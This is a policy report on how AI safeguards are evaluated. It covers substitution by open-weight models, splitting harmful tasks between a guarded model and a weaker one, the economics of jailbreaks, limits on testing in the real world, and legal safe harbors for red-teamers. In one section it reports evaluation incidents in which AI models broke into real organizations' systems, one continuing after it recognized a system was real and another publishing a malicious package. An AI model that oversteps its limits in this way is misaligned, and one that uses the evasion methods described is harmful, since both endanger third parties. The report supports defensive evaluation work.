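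Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Two government assessments from July 2026 did not include such tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, examined Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 but did not test a version with its refusals removed, so *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two open-weight models without trying to optimize them and expects that it slightly underestimated both.

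### Sharing the work between two models

A misuser may not need a dangerous answer from the guarded model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how an attacker can split a harmful task and give each part to the model best suited to it. A capable, well-guarded model gets the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model that refuses less gets the easy but malicious ones. In the paper's experiments, such combinations succeeded at much higher rates than either model alone in producing vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets.

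The models have changed since 2024, but the method still applies wherever a project can be split this way. The guarded model never writes anything harmful, so its classifiers may have nothing to block and the account may get no flags. A search for universal jailbreaks would also miss the method, since the attacker doesn't use a jailbreak.

Google's and Bitsight's findings about stolen AI access suggest that some criminals and state-linked groups turn to open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse. It found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which are edited to remove refusals. This result doesn't show what terrorists do with these models.

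None of this shows a novice getting biological help from an altered model. But we would probably not hear of such a case, because a developer can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. There are no equivalents of the threat reports that show how people misuse hosted models.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much work a substitute can take over depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. That is a gap of 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

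UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test one hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a more recent estimate for GLM-5.3.

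| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
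| Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

UK AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its hacking results, and none of the figures in the table measures biological misuse. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to help but doesn't show how good its help is.

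The size of the gap is also disputed. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes standard tests for using simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that models train with, which could affect the comparison in either direction.

An assessor can't tell from an average lag whether a particular model answers a particular request well enough to be useful. The developer can find out by running the red team's harmful requests through the best open-weight models, with the refusals removed, and grading the answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. This needs no outside permission, and the computing can be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

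The developer would have to repeat the exercise. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a hosted model sold for a year will have equally capable open-weight competitors for about half of that time.

### Less effort to evade, less harm added

Clymer and colleagues let their testers consult other AI models, but they grade only the guarded model's answers. They also assume that a novice will make the same requests, in the same order, as he would to a model without safeguards. But a novice with a good substitute model would ask it first and go to the guarded model only with the remaining requests.

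Suppose a project needs n answers and the substitute can't handle h of them. The misuser then has to get past the safeguards h times instead of n times. How much effort this saves depends on the kind of jailbreak he uses. With U and v again standing for the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak and a narrow one, and ignoring bans:

- effort without a substitute = the smaller of U and n × v
- effort with a substitute = the smaller of U and h × v

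If h × v is still larger than U, the substitute saves almost nothing, because the misuser needs the universal jailbreak anyway. With U at 100 hours and v at 10, someone who needs fifty answers saves time only if the substitute handles more than forty of them. Each answer beyond the fortieth saves ten hours.

The substitute also changes the harm that the guarded model adds. Clymer and colleagues estimate added harm by comparing a world in which people can use the model with one in which they can't. Their formula can be simplified to:

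added harm = a × D × (P₁ − P₀)

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, P₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the guarded model is available, and P₀ is the chance when it isn't. A good open-weight model raises P₀, because people can succeed without the guarded model. If the open-weight model answers every request, the guarded model adds no harm, even though its safeguards haven't changed.

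The same substitute can raise P₁ by making the safeguards quicker to evade. A developer that counts open-weight models in P₀ but takes P₁ from testers who had no substitute will underestimate the added harm, and may even get a negative number. Both estimates must assume access to the same open-weight models. The developer should also publish the evasion effort separately from the added harm, because the effort measures the safeguards, whereas the added harm depends heavily on what other companies have released.

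Better substitutes usually shrink the gap between P₁ and P₀, but not always. If a project needs both a weak model that never refuses and a strong one for the difficult harmless parts, the weak model alone raises P₀ very little, but the pair raises P₁ a lot. The guarded model then adds more harm than it would if the substitute didn't exist. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen, since their combinations of models did much better than either model alone.

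Tse and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on added harm, warning that small increases in risk from successive releases can accumulate into a large one even when every release looks acceptable. If each developer compares its model only with what is already available, nobody is responsible for the rising baseline. On the other hand, NIST observes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that controls on physical materials may matter more.

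### Whether the remaining requests are the hardest

A developer might reply that an open-weight model can take over only the easy requests. The misuser would still need the guarded model for the hardest ones, which is where the safeguards matter most.

Tests of hacking skill partly support this. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a stronger model, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 failed on all 41 tasks to achieve the most difficult outcome, making the browser engine V8 run the attacker's code. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of them, with their system-level safeguards switched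 off.

But the advantage may not last. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox doesn't use V8 and the budgets may have differed, so the two results don't show a trend, but they make it risky to assume that an open-weight model will keep failing at the hard part.

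Another problem with the reply is that a request can be hard to answer correctly and still get past a safeguard easily, because it looks harmless. The Amazon researchers who tested Claude Fable 5 got further by asking it to fix code than by asking it to review the code for security issues. A misuser who sends the malicious but easy parts to a substitute model is left with hard requests that look harmless, which classifiers are least likely to block.

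The developer's reply is stronger where the difficult steps are also clearly dangerous. Biology may have more such steps, because a question about making a virus spread more easily is both advanced and alarming. Anthropic's biological filter blocked even a request for help with a grant application on that subject.

The developer can test the reply by measuring evasion effort on the leftover requests alone. The full curve from Clymer and colleagues isn't suitable because their testers may start with whichever requests are easiest to get answered. If testers fulfil ten requests in the first 20 hours, those may be the ten an open-weight model would have answered anyway. A misuser who needs ten others might get them in less time, or might still be trying after 200 hours.

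## No trying out of the answers in the real world

A misuser who gets an answer past the safeguards still has to use it, and may find that it doesn't work. Rules of engagement usually stop testers from checking this. In biology and chemistry, testers aren't allowed to make anything. They collect answers to set questions, as in the current bounties, and a grader scores the text. In computer security, testers can run code on machines set aside for the test, but they aren't allowed to touch live systems.

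The ban on making things is easy to justify. An attempt to produce a dangerous agent could kill people, and NIST reminds developers that even safe laboratory studies must comply with treaties and regulations. The ban on live targets makes sense because a test can reach systems whose owners never agreed to it, even though penetration testers attack working systems every day with the owner's consent.

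### How a test reached real companies

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment.

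- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company that shared its name with a real website's domain. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
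- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These tests measured what the models could do without the usual classifiers, and nobody was trying to evade a safeguard. But a red-teamer who ran a jailbroken model's attack code on a connected machine would create the same danger. The victims might not notice the attack. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

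The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and Anthropic thinks the model probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had listed the systems in scope. A rule that only bans live systems fails when the tester believes everything in reach is part of the exercise. The rule should name the permitted machines, and the developer should block all other connections and check the block before testing starts.

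### What testers lose and what they get instead

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they leave open whether anyone could use it. A real misuser tries the answer, sees it fail and comes back with a better question. That question may look like ordinary troubleshooting, which a filter is less likely to block. A tester who is barred from trying the answer has no failure to ask about. If follow-up questions get past the safeguards more easily than the original ones, the ban hides a real attack path and makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

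Testers also gain something. A misuser has to find out for himself whether an answer is right, whereas the testers in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues learn their score after every submission. A small model shows how much that is worth. Let j be the hours needed to extract one answer, w the hours needed to try it out, and q the chance that an extracted answer is right. If attempts are independent, the average time to a working answer is:

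- for a tester with a free grader: j ÷ q
- for a misuser: (j + w) ÷ q

Suppose that extracting an answer takes one hour and a quarter of the answers are right. A tester with a grader that checks answers immediately needs four hours on average to get a right one. A misuser who has to spend 40 hours in a laboratory trying each answer needs 164 hours. If the answer is code that he can run in six minutes, he needs 4.4 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why a grader gives testers a large advantage in a biology test and a small one in a hacking test.

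The model still overestimates how much a laboratory novice learns from a trial, because it assumes that he can interpret the result. He may fail with a correct answer because his technique is poor. Let s be the chance that he succeeds when the answer is right. After one failure, the chance that the answer is right falls from q to q(1 − s) ÷ (1 − qs). If q is 50% and s is 20%, it falls only to 44%, so he has learned almost nothing from a week of work. He would learn much more from code that fails to run.

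Hackers can often practise, too. NIST distinguishes between debugging an exploit against a local target, which allows many attempts, and using it against a closely monitored remote one, which leaves little room for failed attempts. When the target is software that anyone can install, testers can try an attack on their own copy, as a criminal would, so the ban on live systems does little to limit them. The ban matters more when the target is a particular company's network, which outsiders can't copy.

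### Three ways to grade an answer

The grading design determines how much of this advantage testers keep. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues describe three designs, which differ in what the tester knows beforehand and in the penalty for a wrong submission. "Conservative" here means likely to make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

| Design | How realistic | How conservative | Main weakness |
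|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers, with a heavy penalty for each wrong submission | Most: the penalty stands for the setback of acting on bad information | Least | Breaks down if testers already know the answers |
| Hidden answers, with free submissions at most once every five minutes | Less: a misuser gets no free verdicts | More | Also breaks down if testers know the answers |
| Answers known in advance, with free submissions | Least: the tester can see exactly where the model is wrong and steer it | Most | The tester may put the answer in his prompt and have the model repeat it, which the developer must detect and forbid |

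Telling every tester the answers removes the main weakness of the first two designs but makes the test less realistic. Clymer and colleagues choose the middle design for their main case and note that Anthropic had used it in a bounty.

The middle design is generous despite its five-minute limit. A tester can get twelve verdicts an hour, or nearly a hundred in a working day, while a misuser whose laboratory trials take a week gets only one in that time. Even the penalty design is generous, because the tester learns for certain that the answer was wrong.

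Clymer and colleagues don't say how large the penalty should be. The time needed to try out an answer is a reasonable starting point. In the example above, a tester submits three wrong answers on average before a right one, so a 40-hour penalty would raise his average from 4 hours to 124. He would probably also start checking answers more carefully before submitting them, as a sensible misuser would.

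When misusers can run the code themselves, free submissions are close to realistic, and a large penalty would make the safeguards look too strong. The penalty suits laboratory work better, if the questions are new to the testers. A long-running programme that reuses its questions should probably assume that testers know the answers and accept the most conservative design.

Under all three designs, a wrong answer can get a high score. Responses are scored by comparison with the unguarded model's, so a jailbreak that reproduces that model's mistake can get full marks. How often this matters depends on how far people get when they act on these models' answers.

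### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Staff taught safety but no technique, and participants could try each task as often as they liked.

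The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. In cell culture, the AI group had a success rate of 68.8%, against 55.3% for the others, and succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one fixed in advance, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

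The trial measured the stage after a successful jailbreak, when someone already has the model's help and has to do something with it. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test jailbreaking. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 still failed the core sequence.

The DNA assembly task shows that an answer can seem helpful when it isn't. Participants had to pick the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

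So a red team that extracts ten answers has not shown that a novice could use all ten. For models of that generation, counting every extracted answer as real help would overstate the harm, probably by a lot.

How reassuring the trial is depends on the size of effect that worries us. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing such studies to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. For the core sequence, the trial's interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, which excludes a fivefold gain but not a doubling. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a success rate of under 2% to about 17% for people with AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

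NIST advises evaluators to look closely at the best performers in such studies, because a few unusually capable novices may pose a serious risk even when the average gain is small. Four successes are too few for that kind of analysis.

The other limit is that the trial tested older models. Trials take months to plan and run, and developers have since released much stronger models. For that reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Under the test for whether another team has already measured a path, this trial doesn't count for a 2026 model. NIST describes a shortcut of comparing a new model with one that has been through a laboratory study, but this is reassuring only if the new model scores clearly lower, which a new flagship model almost never does. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using ordinary benchmark scores to predict the gain, but very few trials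 exist to establish the relationship, and in this trial benchmarks were a poor guide.

### Closed networks instead of live targets

Computer security has a better substitute for real-world testing, because testers can attack a network built for that purpose, called a cyber range. NIST suggests using cyber ranges to test whether a model can move from machine to machine, keep its foothold and evade common defences.

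Ranges improve on simple capture-the-flag puzzles, which NIST describes as smaller than real targets and deliberately solvable. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level puzzles set by UK AISI in spring 2026. AISI says such puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. It therefore built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, on which GLM-5.2 later stalled. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

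AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so luck could explain much of the gap between the two versions.

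The ranges are also easier than most real networks. AISI calls them small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI said the ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any consequence for setting off an alert.

Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended 32-step range. If each step carried a 5% chance that a defender noticed and threw the attacker out, only about 19% of attempts would escape notice (0.95³²), and the success rate would fall to about 12%. The 5% is invented, and a patient attacker would take quieter steps, but the calculation shows that we can't learn much about a defended network from a range without defenders. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according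 to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

These results show what a model can do when someone tells it to attack and gives it network access, so they aren't evidence about safeguards. A red team could use the same ranges to run attack code that testers have extracted from a guarded model. The developer would then learn whether the code works instead of relying on a grader's opinion of the text.

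### Proxies that are easier or harder than the real task

The harmless virus and the closed network are safe proxies, tasks that require the same abilities as the dangerous one without the danger. NIST ranks these proxies just behind tests that closely match the real task, and ahead of tests that cover only one step or a loosely related skill. A proxy can still be easier than the real task in some respects and harder in others.

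| Proxy | Easier than the real task | Harder than the real task |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues | Researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA work and split the project into separate tasks | At most 156 hours of work, with no study outside those hours and no advice from other people |
| UK AISI's ranges | No defenders, and the attacker starts inside the network | One fixed network, so the attacker can't look for a weaker victim |
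| Harmless questions in a jailbreak test | The answers may be online | The filter may block the substitute topic more reliably than the real one, if the developer trained it on that topic |

The choice of victim may be the most underrated entry. In Anthropic's first incident, the model struggled to reach its simulated target and then got into a real company's systems instead. Anthropic reports that the models relied on basic techniques in these incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords. The simulation's set-up may have been faulty, so this doesn't prove that the simulated target was harder to break into. But an attacker who will accept any victim can keep looking until he finds one with weak security. If only one system in 10,000 were weak enough, a scan of 9,000 systems, like the one in Anthropic's third incident, would still have about a 59% chance of finding at least one.

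People who fail at a proxy that is easier than the real task in every respect would also fail at the real task, and people who succeed at one that is harder in every respect would also succeed at the real task. The proxies in the table are easier in some respects and harder in others, so neither failure nor success is conclusive by itself. For instance, the low success rate in the laboratory trial might have been even lower if the novices had needed to buy their own equipment, or higher if they had had six months.

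Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test proxies by experiment. They would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, measure how similar the tasks are, and apply a proxy's results to the dangerous task only if those results predict results on similar safe tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. That is a low bar for a decision about weapons, and nobody can check whether the prediction extends from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

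NIST's more modest advice is to use several comparable tasks, write down the assumptions that link each to the real one, and ask scientific and national security experts to judge those assumptions. A developer could also choose one proxy task that experts agree is easier than the real task and another that they agree is harder. If testers fail at the easier one, the ban on real trials has probably hidden nothing important. If they succeed at the harder one, the developer should assume that a misuser would succeed at the real task too. If they succeed at the easier one but fail at the harder one, the developer should record the effect of this rule as "unknown".

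## What a safe harbor covers and who is left out

Testers avoid some methods that no rule forbids because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of an account. An organization can address that fear by issuing a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal or account action against testers who follow stated conditions.

### What the promise contains

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, drafted model wording that AI developers could adopt. The legal half has four commitments:

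- The developer treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.
- It makes no claim under copyright law against a tester who gets around its technical protections.
- It waives any terms of use that would forbid the research, for that purpose only.
- If someone else sues the tester, it makes known that the tester acted in good faith.

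Under the technical half of a safe harbor, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers' accounts, offers an appeal when it restricts an account, and reinstates anyone it penalized wrongly. In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep their findings confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

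A company can offer testers a legal safe harbor without a technical one. They then needn't fear a lawsuit from the company, but they can still lose the account they rely on for the rest of their work.

### Whom the promise doesn't bind

A safe harbor binds only the organization that issues it. Several others could still act against a tester.

| Who could act | What they could do | What the developer's promise changes |
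|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sue, or close the account | Rules out a lawsuit; protects the account only if it says so |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Enforce its own terms | Nothing, unless the host makes the same promise |
| Another customer whose data the test exposes | Sue | The developer can vouch for the tester |
| Prosecutors | Bring charges | Helps where the offence is access without permission, but doesn't bind them |
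| Export and weapons authorities | Impose penalties | Nothing |

The cloud host matters because the same model often runs on several companies' systems. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, serves OpenAI's models from Microsoft's cloud, so a safe harbor from OpenAI wouldn't stop Microsoft from closing a tester's account there. The terms should name the products and interfaces the safe harbor covers.

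For other customers, an AI developer could copy a rule almost word for word from the bug bounty of GitHub, which hosts software code. GitHub passes the substance of a report to an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission.

Criminal law is harder for a safe harbor to address, because some content is illegal to create for any purpose. Longpre and colleagues note that asking a model for certain material can be a crime in some places, even for a red-teamer. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Thorn, a child-protection organization with specialists in offenders' tactics, would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

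Only a government can fix that. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a November 2025 letter to another member of the House of Lords, Hanson announced a "technology testing defence" for people who test whether AI models will produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The plan was to let "authorised testers" from technology firms and child safety charities examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The bill as a whole became law at the end of April 2026.

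Weapons and export law raise a similar problem for biological and chemical tests. Under US export rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. A bounty with testers from several countries could break these rules if a jailbreak got the model to reveal such information. Proxy questions reduce the risk. The model itself can also become subject to controls. After the June 2026 order, no promise by Anthropic could have let a foreign tester keep using Claude Fable 5.

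### The Justice Department's policy

The closest thing to a government safe harbor in the United States is a May 2022 Department of Justice policy that directs federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. It also considers a breach of a website's terms of service insufficient by itself to justify federal charges. A tester who jailbreaks a model through his own account has usually broken only the terms of service, so this part of the policy probably helps him most.

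The policy covers only one federal statute, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil lawsuits. A later administration could withdraw it without Congress. Its definition also refers to security flaws, and it isn't obvious that an AI model's dangerous answer about a virus is one. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this.

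### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for one that would cover "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

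In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, denied the researchers' request for an exemption from Section 1201, the DMCA's anti-hacking provision, by adopting the Copyright Office's recommendations in full. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, had supported allowing the research.

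The denial is less of a setback than it sounds, because ordinary jailbreaking needs no exemption if it isn't circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the office also clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate Section 1201.

That reading is less reassuring for someone who bypasses a login or an account block. Microsoft relied partly on the circumvention law in its suit over stolen keys, so a tester who imitates that kind of access has more reason to worry than one who only writes prompts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

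### Seven developers and their suspended researchers

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed seven developers' policies from around the beginning of 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for conventional security research. None of these safe harbors clearly protected people who tested for jailbreaks or harmful output, though OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbor but allowed deliberate attacks if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately.

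Account enforcement was even less predictable. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for blocking them, and the review found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney).

According to the paper, these gaps led to researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often Midjourney, while doing public-interest work. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or what prompted them. The only researcher it names is Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Southen co-wrote the paper, and his case concerned copyright, not weapons. It is good evidence that suspensions happen, but a poor guide to how often they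 interrupt the kind of test this report covers.

More than 350 people signed an open letter asking companies to adopt the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. The platform also has an older safe harbor for conventional security research. The table draws on the announcement and on HackerOne's help page *Safe Harbor*, which explains both safe harbors.

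| Clause | What the tester gets | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The adopter recognizes good-faith AI research as permitted, including attempts to bypass safety measures | Covers only AI systems the adopter owns or controls |
| Legal action | The adopter refrains from it | Other parties can still act |
| Terms of service | A limited exemption | How limited; the announcement doesn't mention account bans |
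| Third-party claims | The adopter supports the researcher | What the support consists of, such as whether it includes legal costs |
| Judging good faith | The adopter shouldn't decide alone; both sides look to common practice | Who decides if they still disagree |
| Withdrawal | No removal after the fact | Clear evidence of bad faith means the protection never applied |

The good-faith clause fills the gap that Longpre and colleagues considered most important, but testers may still lack protection from account bans. The "limited exemptions" from the terms of service could include that protection, though a tester would want it in writing.

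Adopting the safe harbor text doesn't change what a programme puts in scope. If the rules forbid a method such as account takeover, that method and any attack path that depends on it stay forbidden. The safe harbor helps with methods that the rules neither allow nor forbid.

It isn't clear whether any large AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but the AI version is optional. The announcement of the AI version lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any adopters. CyberScoop's report from the same month also names none, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to its questions. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne programme page, so an assessor can quickly check a particular bounty. The assessor should record the date of the check, since a company can add the badge at any time.

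### Laws proposed and passed in 2026

New legislation mostly does not address researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the vulnerability-disclosure project Disclose.io, examines ten bills in seven US states, four of which are now law (in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut). The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

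Disclose.io focuses mainly on people who use a model to test other systems, but its argument also applies to people who attack the model itself. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to treat an ambiguous user as a threat. Disclose.io labels this an inference, and developers were refusing requests from such users before any of the bills existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to helping testers. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, so an authorized test doesn't count. But the definition doesn't stop a developer from banning the tester.

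Proposals in Congress concentrate on official auditors. The contents list of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), includes audits by licensed organizations and protection for whistleblowers, but no safe harbor for outside researchers. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as relying on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. These evaluators would have secure access and a clear legal position, but they would be a small group, chosen partly for their willingness to register.

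The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to give independent evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting user data and following the disclosure procedure. The promise protects only evaluators whom the developer has admitted, so someone who starts testing without an invitation still depends on the developer's general terms.

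### How legal doubt changes a result

A safe harbor first affects which methods testers try. As an invented example, suppose a tester is considering an unusual technique with a 2% chance of winning a $50,000 reward, worth $1,000 on average. If he sees a 1% chance of a dispute that would cost him $200,000, his expected loss is $2,000 and he will drop the idea. If a credible safe harbor cuts that chance to 0.1%, his expected loss falls to $200 and the technique is worth trying. The calculation is quite different for a criminal, who has already accepted the legal risk.

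A rule listed as "not stated" can still restrict testers. If the terms don't mention scripts or second accounts, careful testers will probably work by hand from one account, and their report may not mention the methods they didn't try.

Wording borrowed from conventional security can have the same effect. Under Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That is sensible for a flaw in a server, where one harmless demonstration is enough. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty calls for answers to all ten questions, but people who report jailbreaks outside the bounty may follow the general policy. They would then stop after the first answer, without learning whether the technique works for the other nine questions.

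Doubt about whether they are protected also affects which models researchers study. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could run them on their own computers without risking an account ban. We learn little from that work about the safeguards of hosted models, the models a red team most needs to test.

The second effect is on who takes part. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for others to go first, choose milder topics, or believe they need contacts inside a company to get into its access programme. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that people outside elite institutions fear that criticizing a company will hurt their chances of a job there. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge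 that it leaves out anyone who was deterred entirely. The effect could therefore be larger than these accounts suggest, or smaller, since the people who gave them wanted the rules to change.

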